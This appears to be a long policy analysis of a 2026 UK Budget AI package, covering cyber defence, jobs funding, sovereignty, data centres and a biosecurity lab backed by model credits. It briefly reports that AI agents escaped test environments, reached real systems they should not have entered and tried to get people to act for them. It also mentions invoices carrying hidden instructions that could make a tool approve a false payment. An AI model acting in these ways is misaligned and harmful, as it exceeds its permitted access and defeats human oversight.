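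All of this concerns private firms, but the Treasury's argument also covered public services. DSIT left public administration, education and health out of its survey. The argument is more plausible for public services, because councils and hospitals hold records that people must hand over, and they cannot close for a month after an attack. An official deciding whether to connect an AI agent to a benefits system has good reason to check first how many security flaws the system has, so the Cabinet Office's claim that repairing government code would support adoption is reasonable, though untested.

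### People use AI more than their employers do

In May and June 2026, 55% of working people in Great Britain told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, compared with the 35% of firms that reported using it. The first figure includes use for study, so the two are not fully comparable, but many people evidently started using AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it. The ONS also cited research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which about 36% of UK workers reported using AI, fewer than in the United States (43%) but more than in France, Germany or Italy.

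People can use AI without trusting it. Someone who lets a chatbot tidy up an email may still object to one deciding who sees a doctor first. The ONS figures show only that distrust has not stopped most workers from using AI, at least where they can choose the task and check the result. People who rely on a public service usually can do neither, so they may be harder to persuade to accept AI there.

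Narayan said in his October speech that people were "naturally anxious about their jobs" and about their children's future, and Healey said he shared the concerns of working people. The worries these ministers described are about what AI will do when it works as intended, and better cyber defence does not address them. If public unease is what slows adoption, most of the October money was spent on a different problem.

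Informal use of AI also creates a security problem. Firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most often get their AI from free software, according to the ONS, and staff who paste customer records into a free tool may be sending them to a service their employer has never checked. Employers can mostly fix this themselves with a list of approved tools, a rule about customer data and someone for staff to ask.

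### Protecting the country and checking a product

Suppose a small accountancy firm is considering buying an AI tool that reads clients' invoices. The partners will want to know how often it gets a figure wrong and where the clients' data goes. Careful partners will also ask whether a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to make the tool approve a false payment, and who would be liable.

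Evidence that answers such questions is called assurance. It comes from tests, audits and certificates that show whether a product works as its maker claims and is safe for its intended use. Most of the October security money pays for protection against threats to the country as a whole rather than for assurance. The biosecurity programme is the largest item and the least relevant to the accountants' decision. An early warning of a new virus could save many lives and prevent a great deal of economic damage, but it would not help the accountants assess an invoice reader.

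The cyber programmes are a little more relevant to AI adoption. If the NERV Centre finds a flaw in widely used accounting software and the maker fixes it, firms that use the software are safer, whether or not it contains any AI. The AI Security Institute is more relevant still, because it will also work on technical standards. But a model that passes the institute's tests for serious dangers can still make ordinary errors, such as misreading a column of figures.

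Firms have asked for assurance more directly than for national defence. Businesses told DSIT that clearer regulation and industry standards would help, as would funding, training and examples of AI that had worked elsewhere. On Budget day Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, welcomed the focus on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. Allison Gardner, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, argues in a chapter of the British Chambers of Commerce book that assurance and auditing must be central to AI leadership.

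Guidance also costs little, and the summer's incidents suggest that it matters. AI agents broke out of test environments, reached real systems they should not have entered and in some cases tried to get people to act for them. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he also said that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. Together, these statements suggest that the formal standards lag behind what experts already know.

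The government had begun work on this. The NCSC published advice in August on using AI agents securely. Narayan said ministers would consider whether the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's scheme for judging how well organisations manage cyber risks, should cover autonomous systems in more detail. Such changes could reach the accountants sooner than the National Cyber Shield, which he described as a longer-term project.

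### Where the growth figure comes from

HM Treasury put a number only on the last step of its argument, from adoption to growth. On Budget day it said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, a range it took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body funded by mostly rich countries. Reeves had used the same range in June. If the gain lasted all ten years, output per worker would end up about 4% to 14% higher than without it.

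The figure comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 paper by four OECD economists. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) note in a shorter version with the same title that the work does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views. They give the UK and the United States the highest range because both have large finance and technology sectors, where AI can help with more of the work, and because their firms are adopting it more widely. The range for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points.

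Filippucci and colleagues adapted a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu that estimates the national gain by adding up the gains from individual tasks. In its simplest form, it multiplies three numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could help with, the share of that work for which firms use it, and the productivity gain where they do. For example, if AI could help with half of all work, firms used it for 40% of that work, and it made them 30% more productive there, the total gain would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. Over ten years, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year. If firms used AI for only 20% of the suitable work, the gain would halve.

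Each of the paper's three scenarios assumes a path for how quickly firms take up AI. The result can therefore show roughly how much adoption might be worth, but it cannot show that security spending would increase adoption. The paper also does not attribute the gap between Britain and Italy to cyber defence.

Other estimates for the UK are lower. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's official forecaster, expected AI to add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years. The OBR called the effect highly uncertain and thought most of it would come in the second half of the decade. The consultancy BCG estimated 0.3 to 0.8 points in *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*. The top of the range the Treasury quoted is more than 50% higher than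 the OBR's 0.8 points.

Part of the difference is that the OECD scenarios allow for AI becoming more capable than it was at the time of writing. That assumption has held up, but the one about adoption is weaker because few firms use AI extensively, and it is the one the Treasury needed to support.

### The best case for the Treasury

Surveys that ask firms what is currently stopping them from adopting AI can miss the risk of a serious security incident, because respondents rarely list disasters that have not happened yet.

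In November, after the Budget, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses, and called for urgent investment in resilience.

The AI Security Institute's measurements make that timescale believable. According to Narayan, the institute found that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also found that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued at only that rate for two years, models would complete tasks about 28 times as long as they can now. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to find and repair every serious weakness, while an attacker needs to find only one.

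A successful attack could set back adoption in two ways. First, AI tools mostly run in data centres and reach their users over the internet, so a long failure of power or networks would stop people using them. Second, the reaction afterwards could last longer than the disruption itself. Within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, even though the accident killed nobody in Germany. If a rogue agent or an AI-assisted attack shut down British hospitals for a week, ministers and hospital managers might well forbid unrelated uses of AI. Security spending that prevented such an attack would protect years of later adoption, but surveys of the current barriers to adoption would not capture this benefit.

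This argument is reasonable, and better than the Treasury's. It supports the claim that security spending stops adoption from falling, whereas the Treasury promised that the package would "help drive" adoption up. It also supports some items much more than others. "Tech on the cheap" is a problem of old systems and postponed repairs in thousands of separate organisations, which will pay most of the cost of replacing those systems.

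## What stands behind the pledge not to leave workers behind?

Better cyber defences do not help workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI. Ministers separately promised not to leave these workers behind, but most of the money behind that promise in the October package was for research. The clearest direct help for workers, a £15 million-a-year fund for training through trade unions, was announced separately a month earlier.

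### What ministers promised

When HM Treasury published the package on 24 October, Healey described his approach to AI as "one that doesn't leave workers behind and defends our national interest". Narayan had gone further in his speech at Imperial twelve days earlier. He said he would not promise to stop change, but the government would make the public a "central promise": "we will never leave working people to bear the cost of this change".

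Narayan's promise is much harder to keep than a pledge to leave nobody behind, which a government can plausibly say it has met if everyone gets a fair chance to retrain and to share in the growth. Suppose a claims handler on £32,000 a year loses her job to an AI system and finds another at £26,000. To keep Narayan's promise, someone else would have to cover the £6,000 a year she loses, whether taxpayers, her old employer or the company that sold the system. He probably did not mean it that literally, but the Treasury's wording on 24 October was safer.

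Labour ministers had been making the softer promise for at least a year. Kyle (2025) said in *Business Secretary Peter Kyle's Speech at Labour Party Conference 2025* that the party couldn't stop AI from changing the economy any more than it could "hold back the tide", but that the government would "leave nobody behind". In January 2026 Kendall described the government's mission as helping people "through the changes AI inevitably brings".

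Ministers did become more willing to talk about the danger. In March, according to the Morning Star (2026), the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson denied that AI would lead to a jobs massacre. He cited the Industrial Revolution as evidence that new technology changes the nature of work but not the amount of it. Seven months later Narayan used the same period as a warning. They could both be right, since Britain had far more jobs at the end of the nineteenth century than at the start, but this growth did not help the handloom weavers whose trade had disappeared.

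Healey changed his wording too. In *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, given on 7 September, he said he understood and shared "the concerns people do have about AI". He listed the space and resources it takes up first, then the labour market, which he said AI would change "in ways no one – not even economists – fully understand". By 24 October he said he shared "the concerns of working people", in a sentence that no longer mentioned space or resources.

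The pledge may have been a response to job cuts at Barclays. Koopman pointed out that the bank had announced 5,000 cuts only days before the package, as part of an efficiency drive involving AI. Healey also had older reasons to address workers, as a former trade union employee and a member of two unions.

### £10 million a year to study jobs

HM Treasury mentioned the £10 million a year for research on jobs in the third paragraph of its statement, well before the £165 million for biosecurity. It said the money would pay for "understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry" and for working out how Britain should prepare. The Treasury wrote that this would address workers' concerns about AI replacing jobs and make sure the government was "best placed to help people into jobs in future", so the help that the research is supposed to improve would come later.

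The AI Economics Institute is a joint unit of the Treasury and DSIT, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*. It will collect data on who is using AI, study the effects on particular occupations and groups of workers, and model the whole economy. Its staff will be a mix of civil servants and outside economists, following the model of the AI Security Institute. It has taken over DSIT's Future of Work Unit and that unit's existing programme.

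It is still unclear whether the £10 million a year is separate from the institute's £23 million. Koopman listed the two sums separately, and Stan joined them with a "plus", which suggests both reporters thought they were separate. But the takeover of the Future of Work Unit makes an overlap more likely, because research on AI and jobs is already part of the institute's work.

The Treasury may have described the same institute twice, though this is a guess. Koopman called the £23 million "additional", so the institute presumably had some funding already. If that was about £2.3 million a year, the new money would bring the total to £10 million a year. The government will spend about £53 million on this research over three years if the sums are separate, or £30 million if the £10 million a year includes the £23 million.

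### Who would get the training?

HM Treasury also said its investments in Edinburgh and Manchester would create jobs and "new routes to training and skills". The table shows what each item does for workers. It includes the Union Learning Fund, which is not part of the AI package, for comparison.

| Item | Sum | Main activity | Who is likely to benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | Studies | Ministers and officials |
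| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Studies | Ministers and officials |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Probably convenes | Mayoral authorities and their local partners |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy, Edinburgh | £18m | Trains | Future chip designers |
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | No published sum | Trains | Government cyber and AI specialists |
| Union Learning Fund | £15m a year | Supports workers directly | Employees in England whom unions can reach |

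The chip academy and the Manchester centre will train people mostly for scarce technical jobs. This will help the country and the people who get places, but it will do little for the claims handler, who is unlikely to become a chip designer at 45. Some people will get jobs as support staff or suppliers to the new centres, but those jobs will be in Edinburgh and Manchester, while jobs could be lost anywhere.

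The local partnerships are harder to judge, because a partnership with a mayoral authority could mean a retraining scheme for local office workers or a series of meetings between the mayor, a university and some AI companies. England has about fifteen mayoral authorities, so an equal split would give each around £2 million, enough for a small team and some pilot projects. Mayors do at least know their local employers and colleges, and Healey argued in September that they can spot problems "invisible from Whitehall".

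Excluding the annual research money, three items with published sums in the AI package concern jobs or skills: the AI Economics Institute, the chip academy and the local partnerships. They total £71 million, about a tenth of the package's fixed sums. Without the partnerships, whose money may not be spent on jobs or skills, the share is about 6%. None of the package's items, as the government and the press described them, provides income support or redundancy money, gives staff a say over AI at work, or retrains people who have lost their jobs to AI, though the local partnerships might yet do some retraining.

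### The Union Learning Fund

Healey announced the fund's return at the Labour conference in Liverpool on 28 September, five years after the Conservatives cut it. In the published speech, *John Healey addresses party conference for first time as Chancellor* (2026), he promised hope earned "through fiscal discipline, through good work and through strong industries". *In John Healey’s conference speech, a new voice sang old tunes* (Clark, 2026) reported that the fund won him a great cheer.

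The old fund worked largely through union learning representatives, employees trained by their union to help colleagues find and sign up for courses. The idea is that a warehouse worker who struggles with spreadsheets may find it easier to admit this to a colleague than to a manager. Someone who fears that AI will take her job has even more reason not to tell her manager that she lacks skills.

*Union Learning Fund* (Wood and Western, 2026) records the parliamentary answer of 15 October that linked the fund to AI. Mike Wood, a Conservative MP, had asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to itemise the savings that would pay for the fund. Andrew Western, replying for the department, said the fund would help people "adapt as technology, including AI, changes the workplace". It would receive £15 million a year of "additional funding", in England only, from 2027.

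Western also said savings elsewhere in DWP would cover the whole cost, but he did not itemise them. DWP runs the jobcentres and pays unemployment benefits. Workers gain if the savings come from administration, but if employment programmes are cut, the government will be helping people in work partly at the expense of people looking for it.

The fund is also small. England has roughly 28 million people in work, so £15 million comes to about 50p each. Unions will spend it on far fewer people, and Western said they would direct workers to training that employers and existing programmes already provide, which makes the money go further. The fund's limited reach is a bigger problem, because only about one in eight private-sector employees in the UK belongs to a union, and young workers are less likely to belong than older ones.

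### What the unions said

Unions welcomed the fund. The TUC (2026), the federation of most British unions, called it a "real boost" for workers and the economy and said it "rights the wrong" of scrapping the scheme. Equity, the performers' union, said in *John Healey's speech shows trade unions are back* (2026) that the fund would give many working people "skills for the future". Chris Jarvis's *How trade unions have responded to John Healey’s speech at Labour conference* (2026) found that the speech was well received across the union movement, even though Healey had also used it to defend the fiscal rules and argue for welfare reform.

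All of this praise dates from the day of the speech, almost four weeks before the October package. It shows that unions like money for workplace training, which they would help to deliver. It isn't evidence that they support the AI spending or agree that the government has kept its promise on jobs.

Equity, for example, also runs a campaign called "Stop AI Stealing the Show". An actor whose voice a company has copied mainly needs a right to refuse or to be paid, and neither a learning fund nor an economics institute can give her that.

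### Help from existing programmes

The government had already promised much larger sums for training and jobs in the November 2025 Budget. Its *Budget 2025 factsheet* (2025) sets out £1.5 billion over three years for two programmes, the Youth Guarantee and the Growth and Skills Levy. That is about £500 million a year, or fifty times the annual sum for research on AI and jobs.

Cogent Skills' *UK Budget November 2025* (2025) describes two schemes behind the pledge. The Youth Guarantee, which receives £820 million, offers a six-month paid placement to eligible 18 to 21-year-olds who have been on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for 18 months. The state pays all of their wages for 25 hours a week. The Growth and Skills Levy, which receives £725 million, pays for apprenticeships and, from April 2026, for short courses in subjects such as AI, digital skills and engineering. These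 short courses are the closest thing to retraining for people whose work is changing.

*UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes a fund launched in June 2026 to train businesses and help them adopt AI. *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (HM Treasury, 2026), published on the day of the conference speech, describes a package to help people into work, education and training.

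So the government offers workers more than research, but ministers designed most of these programmes for other purposes. The Youth Guarantee responds to youth unemployment, whatever its cause, and a 50-year-old who loses an office job doesn't qualify for a placement. The June fund is meant to speed up adoption, which could put some workers out of a job even as the fund trains others.

She does have some legal protection. An employer that plans to make 100 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must start consulting staff representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal. Employees with two years' service are entitled to redundancy pay. These rules apply whether or not AI is the reason, but only once the employer proposes redundancies. By then it may have bought the software and reorganised the department around it.

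### What is known about AI and British jobs

Barclays' announcement of 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive "involving AI" shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. The bank may be replacing people with software, or it may be closing branches and citing AI to make the cuts sound modern. Even the bank may not know how many of the jobs would have gone without AI.

In its June 2026 prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) wrote that evidence of AI's effects on individual firms or on the whole economy "remains limited", and that the range of plausible outcomes is wide. The effects depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, how they adjust and where displaced workers go, processes the institute described as "not yet well understood".

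The institute's chair, Simon Johnson, has sounded more certain. Johnson, a British-American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on why some countries are rich and others poor. In April, PropertyCasualty360's *AI threatens jobs with dignity says Nobel winning economist* (2026) reported his view that good jobs are at risk and governments need to be ready. According to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI*, which summarises a Financial Times report, he said companies were using AI mainly to cut staff. He expected young people starting work and people on lower-middle incomes to suffer most, unless AI also creates new tasks that need human skills.

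Johnson's view deserves weight, but it is an expert's judgement about where things are heading, not a count of British jobs lost. Youth employment figures don't show how many jobs AI has replaced either. Healey said in September that nearly a million people aged 16 to 24 were not in work, education or training, and that two thirds of them had never had a job. He also said the number had risen after Covid, so AI cannot be the only cause. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare hiring in jobs that AI can do with hiring in similar jobs that it can't.

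The AI Security Institute has tried another approach, which its researchers described on the website of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), an independent research body. They piloted a study with a representative sample of the UK workforce. The study uses O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations into tasks. The researchers turn those tasks into standard tests, give them to people under controlled conditions, and use the results to estimate effects across the economy.

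This could measure how much AI helps with a given task, replacing one of the weaker assumptions in forecasts like the OECD economists'. It can't show what employers will do next. If an accountant finishes a tax return in half the time, her firm could take on twice as many clients or employ half as many accountants. The firm's choice depends on how many more people want an accountant at the new price, which a test of accountants can't measure.

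### Research first, or help first?

There is a good case for doing the research before spending much on new policies, because the right help depends on how the jobs disappear. In March, Tomlinson gave an example, meant to be reassuring, of a company that hires six or seven people where it would once have hired ten. Nobody at that company loses a job, so nobody gets redundancy pay or has a right to consultation. Instead, three or four applicants are turned down and never find out why. If most of the harm happens this way, a generous redundancy scheme would not reach the people affected, and the Youth Guarantee would be better suited to helping them.

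A mistake could also waste public money and workers' time. For example, a government might retrain 100,000 people as junior programmers just as AI took over that work. In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute said it would build models and scenarios to support policy decisions "under uncertainty", so it does not intend to wait until it is sure.

The case against waiting rests partly on Healey's own figures. He said in September that, on some measures, the capability of the leading AI models was doubling every four months. The institute's new money lasts three years. Nine doublings in that time would make the models about 500 times as capable on those measures. Employers change much more slowly than the models do, and higher test scores don't necessarily lead to job losses. Still, a careful study of how firms used AI in 2026 may describe a different technology from the one workers face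 when the study is published.

IFOW has argued that the government should act sooner, and start helping while it studies the problem. It urged the government to turn in 2026 from "buying time and hoping for the best" to investing in technology that improves jobs and managing the transition for people and smaller firms. IFOW also supports research. It had recommended a Future of Work Unit in a review whose final report it launched in January 2025 with a speech by Patrick Vallance, who now chairs the AI Taskforce, and it welcomed the unit when the government set it up.

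That seems right, because some help is worth giving whatever the research finds. A person who loses a job needs an income and advice about finding another, whether the cause was AI, foreign competition or bad management. The government evidently accepts this, since it brought back the Union Learning Fund without waiting for the institute. It can sensibly delay help aimed at particular occupations, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

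£10 million would pay for £2,000 of retraining for each of the 5,000 jobs Barclays is cutting, with nothing left for the rest of the year. Spending it on research instead is reasonable if the findings change how the government uses the hundreds of millions it already spends on skills and employment.

Narayan's comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833 is less favourable to the institute. There were only four inspectors, but they could enter a mill and enforce the law. The institute's economists can tell ministers which workers are losing out, but it is up to ministers to act. Ministers' next big opportunity is the 2027 Spending Review, when the institute will be about a year old. If it has no useful advice on retraining or income support in time, departments may have to fund any new help from budgets that ministers have already fixed.

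## Does the package make Britain less dependent on foreign AI?

The package should make Britain better at testing foreign AI and defending itself against it, but will do little to reduce how much foreign AI the country uses. Two American companies have promised up to £200 million in model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab. At face value, that is more than the package spends on British AI companies and chip design.

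Ministers made the claim in stronger and weaker forms. HM Treasury wrote on 24 October that the investment "cuts UK dependence on other countries", and later promised to "make sure the UK isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". Narayan said more modestly in the same statement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". One good British chip company would arguably meet Narayan's standard. To end its reliance on foreign technology entirely, Britain would have to replace nearly all the leading AI models and the chips they run on, which no government could do with a few hundred million pounds.

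### What sovereignty could mean

Healey promised an approach built on security and sovereignty, and ministers meant three things by sovereignty. Sometimes they meant ownership, where British investors or the state own the companies that make the technology, so profits and big decisions stay in Britain. Sometimes they meant control of infrastructure and data, so that the computers are in Britain, under British law, and someone in Britain can decide who uses them in a shortage. Sometimes they meant competence, the ability to test systems made elsewhere and defend the country against them.

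A country can have its own AI companies, data centres or expertise without having the others. A British start-up may rent all its computing power from an American company, and the servers in an Essex data centre may all be American-owned. The AI Security Institute has no leading model of its own but knows more about what such models can do than most companies that buy them.

### Owning companies: the fund, public contracts and chips

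The Sovereign AI Fund is the main measure that addresses ownership. TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund* describes the unit that runs it as a venture capital fund within government. The unit buys shares in young companies and offers them grants, research support and time on public supercomputers. By June, according to Reeves, it had made three equity investments and given computing power to six companies.

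The extra £60 million raises the fund to about £560 million and comes with a new focus on physical and industrial AI, which includes robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing (Ingham, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026). The fund's first investments after the Budget fit both its old and new priorities. On 11 November, Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced backing for Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London. On 23 November, Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) announced an investment in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems.

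Robotics is a sensible choice for a fund of this size. On the day of Ingham's article, the same magazine reported that OpenAI had cut its valuation to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, the whole Sovereign AI Fund would buy less than 0.1% of the company. A robotics company needs less money to get started, and British factories and the armed forces are possible customers, though its robots may still depend on American chips.

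Owning some shares in a company doesn't keep it British, either. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer that the government calls the UK's most valuable company, has belonged mostly to Japan's SoftBank since 2016, and its shares trade in New York. A 2021 law lets ministers block takeovers of AI and chip companies on national security grounds, at almost no cost to the Treasury. But if they used that power often, investors would be less willing to back British founders. The better argument for the fund is that companies have less need to sell if they can raise money at home.

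The £60 million R&D Procurement Scheme helps companies by making the government their customer. A public contract brings in revenue and gives a start-up something to show other buyers, without the founders giving up shares. Unlike an investment, it also tests whether the product is useful.

The government had already announced a much larger version for chips. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, set aside £400 million for specialised chips for a new public supercomputer. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it performs well enough. It covers new chips for inference, which means running a trained model. The government described the £400 million as an opportunity for AI hardware companies "including the strong pipeline of UK firms", so foreign companies can presumably compete for it too. If they win, researchers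 will get a good computer, but Britain will depend on foreign companies as much as before.

The October package's own contribution on chips is the £18 million design academy. Chips designed by its graduates would very likely be made in Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The UK government wrote in June that it would "not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains", and would aim for "strategic leverage" in the areas that matter most. Britain would still need Taiwan, but other countries would also need Britain, as they already do for Arm's chip designs. This is a more realistic aim than cutting dependence, and it is a pity the Treasury didn't repeat it in October.

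CHERI, a British technology in the plan, could support both British ownership and security. It builds memory protection into a computer's processor, which makes whole classes of software flaw much harder to exploit. The PHP flaws that took government websites offline in October involved corrupted memory. The June plan included £18 million for research on hardware security, the same amount the academy will get.

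### Controlling infrastructure: the data centre agreement

None of the items with a published sum in the Budget AI package pays for data centres. The government addressed infrastructure in a separate agreement, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on Budget day. It offers developers help with electricity connections and planning in return for meeting certain standards.

HM Treasury argued that as the NHS, defence and other critical services come to depend on AI, the country "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas". Domestic data centres would give Britain more options if computing power became scarce worldwide. The Treasury estimated that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. If those centres ran constantly at full power, they would use about a sixth as much electricity as the whole country does now.

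The covenant sets five tests, covering energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and suppliers, and security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, but requires this only of "strategic" ones that want extra help. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), that help includes reserving grid connections, transferring connection contracts from other projects and, in exceptional cases, allowing temporary power generation on site. The blog found no penalty for failing a test.

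Two of the tests directly concern self-reliance. In the one on suppliers, HM Treasury wants developers to make "a meaningful contribution to the development and deployment of British AI hardware". Such a contribution could be worth more to a company like Fractile than anything in the October package, since a single large data centre may buy billions of pounds' worth of chips. But HM Treasury gives no figure for what counts as "meaningful".

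The security test comes closest to giving the government real control. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, operators should give the NHS and other public services secure access to computing power, work with the NCSC, share information with the government and take part in exercises on prioritising essential services. An exercise might practise deciding whether a hospital's diagnostic system or a video app gets the last available machines. This practice is useful, but in a real shortage ministers would also need the legal power to enforce their decision.

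None of the five tests in the blog's summary concerns who owns the data centre. Ownership matters because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, gives protection from foreign subpoenas as one reason to process sensitive data in "sovereign environments", but a building in Britain with an American operator may not provide that protection. Macfarlanes also points out that Britain will build its infrastructure around models trained abroad if it has enough computing power to run AI but not to train it.

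It is also unclear how many of the data centres will be built. The day after the Budget, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported research by Science Works showing that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and more than two fifths had no announced tenant. Microsoft had already pulled out of a large project in Essex with the British start-up Nscale, after delays in getting power.

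The Microsoft case supports the government's view that electricity is the obstacle, but the missing tenants suggest another. Will Stone, who contributed to the research, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". The missing tenants are weak evidence of low demand, because developers sometimes keep a customer's name secret or find one late. But if he is right, faster grid connections could lead to buildings without tenants.

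Investors also do not yet know which projects will qualify, because the government has not defined "strategic". Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* expected that uncertainty over the conditions would complicate developers' decisions.

### Testing and defending against foreign systems

Most of the package's money goes to competence, where the claim of greater self-reliance is strongest. The AI Security Institute can use its extra £120 million to assess models itself, so ministers do not have to rely on what developers tell them. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the government has also promised the institute dedicated computing power, so it need not borrow machines from the companies whose models it tests.

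Britain still depends on foreign AI companies for early access to their models. A legal right to test models before release would reduce this dependence more cheaply than any fund, but only while the companies wanted to sell in Britain enough to accept this condition.

Cyber defence has the same limit. The security company Wiz used American models to find the PHP flaws. *UK pledges to spend £600m*, a Sky News report republished by Black Country Radio, says that NCSC experts worked with OpenAI to contain the fallout. The agents in the National Cyber Shield may well run on American models too. That would be reasonable if those models are the best at the job, since patients don't benefit from a hospital's defence system being British if it misses attacks. But it would make British cyber security depend more on American companies.

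### The hard case: £200 million in credits for the biosecurity lab

Nowhere are security and self-reliance harder to reconcile than in the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out what the companies will add:

| Company | Promised support |
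|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100m in computing power and model credits; access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research; "will look to provide" access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biology models, and expertise |

The Cabinet Office added the public money to the American companies' promises and described the lab as having backing of "up to £300mn". But *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the credits in that total are not cash. The lab cannot use them to pay a virologist or buy a freezer.

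The credits cost the companies more when their computers are busy. Suppose a company charges £10 to process a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and spends £4 on running the machines. Credits with a face value of £100 million would then cost it £40 million, or less if the machines would otherwise stand idle. If the company has more customers than it can serve, it could have sold the tokens it gives away, so the credits cost it closer to £100 million.

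The credits' value to the lab depends on how much AI it can use. A lab with 100 scientists would have to use £400,000 of credits per scientist per year to spend £200 million in five years. AI agents running day and night could use that much, but a lab paying from its own budget would probably buy less AI and spend the rest on people and equipment. An expiry date would also reduce the credits' value. The Cabinet Office's announcement included no terms for the credits, and Stan noted that it gave no period for the public money either.

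OpenAI's "trusted access" may be worth more than the credits. AI companies limit how much their models will help with dangerous biology, because the same answer could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers who defend against pathogens often run into these limits. The access comes through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, and presumably lets approved researchers do work that OpenAI would block for ordinary customers. The government could not easily get this from anyone else, whatever it paid.

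But the lab could also become dependent this way. Over a few years, its staff would write software around particular models, check the results and learn which kinds of mistake to expect. When the credits ran out, they would have to pay the normal price or do much of that work again with another model. A company could also change its terms or withdraw a model, or the US government could restrict foreign access, perhaps during a pandemic, when the lab would need the model most. Having several suppliers reduces the risk. The lab could reduce it further by keeping a second model ready for essential work, ideally one it can run on its own computers.

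The conflict of interest is more awkward. The government's AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the government will now also have a laboratory that relies on both companies' support. If the institute found that a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, ministers would have to decide whether to publish the finding or press the company to delay the release, knowing that the company could reduce its support for the lab. The companies already have some influence of this kind because they control early access to their models, and the credits would give them more.

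The lab will be independent and separate from the institute, which should help, but it has its own conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office said the lab's research would cover biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and some of those risks may come from models made by the lab's supporters. The lab will also help the medicines regulator prepare rules for AI-designed drugs, a market where Google's parent company already has a business, Isomorphic Labs.

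This shows why the lab needs published rules on conflicts of interest, although it doesn't show that any company has influenced a test or plans to. The Cabinet Office announced the lab without any such rules. Work on them could naturally start with the lab's scientific advisory committee, whose details are still to come. The most useful rules would stop companies from vetoing what the lab publishes or withdrawing credits in response to a finding.

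HM Treasury presented the credits as "a vote of confidence" in Britain's AI expertise and its work against biological threats. That is partly fair, since the companies could have supported a laboratory in another country, and a government with no expertise would have had less to offer them. But the companies also gain expert users, publicity for supporting a good cause, and goodwill from a government that tests their products and may later regulate them. Other companies seem to see the attraction too. Earlier in October, according to Stan, Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research.

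Accepting the help is probably right for this purpose. If a new virus is spreading, how quickly a model recognises it matters much more than where the model was built. But the credits make Britain safer by increasing its reliance on American technology, which the Treasury promised to reduce in the same statement that listed them.

### Critics who wanted more British AI, and one who feared losing American AI

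A month before the Budget, a group of technology executives asked for far more than the package offered, in an open letter to Burnham and Narayan coordinated by the British AI lab Cosine (Koopman, 2026, *Resilience or reliance*). They wanted the government to treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure", publish a plan for sovereign AI within 90 days and agree a ten-year strategy with the other parties. They also wanted critical infrastructure not to depend on any single AI model.

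*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that executives want at least £20 billion over five years. This would include public investment, guaranteed purchases and joint investment with companies, and would pay for computing power, electricity, data centres and networks. The whole Budget AI package, £685 million, is about 3% of that.

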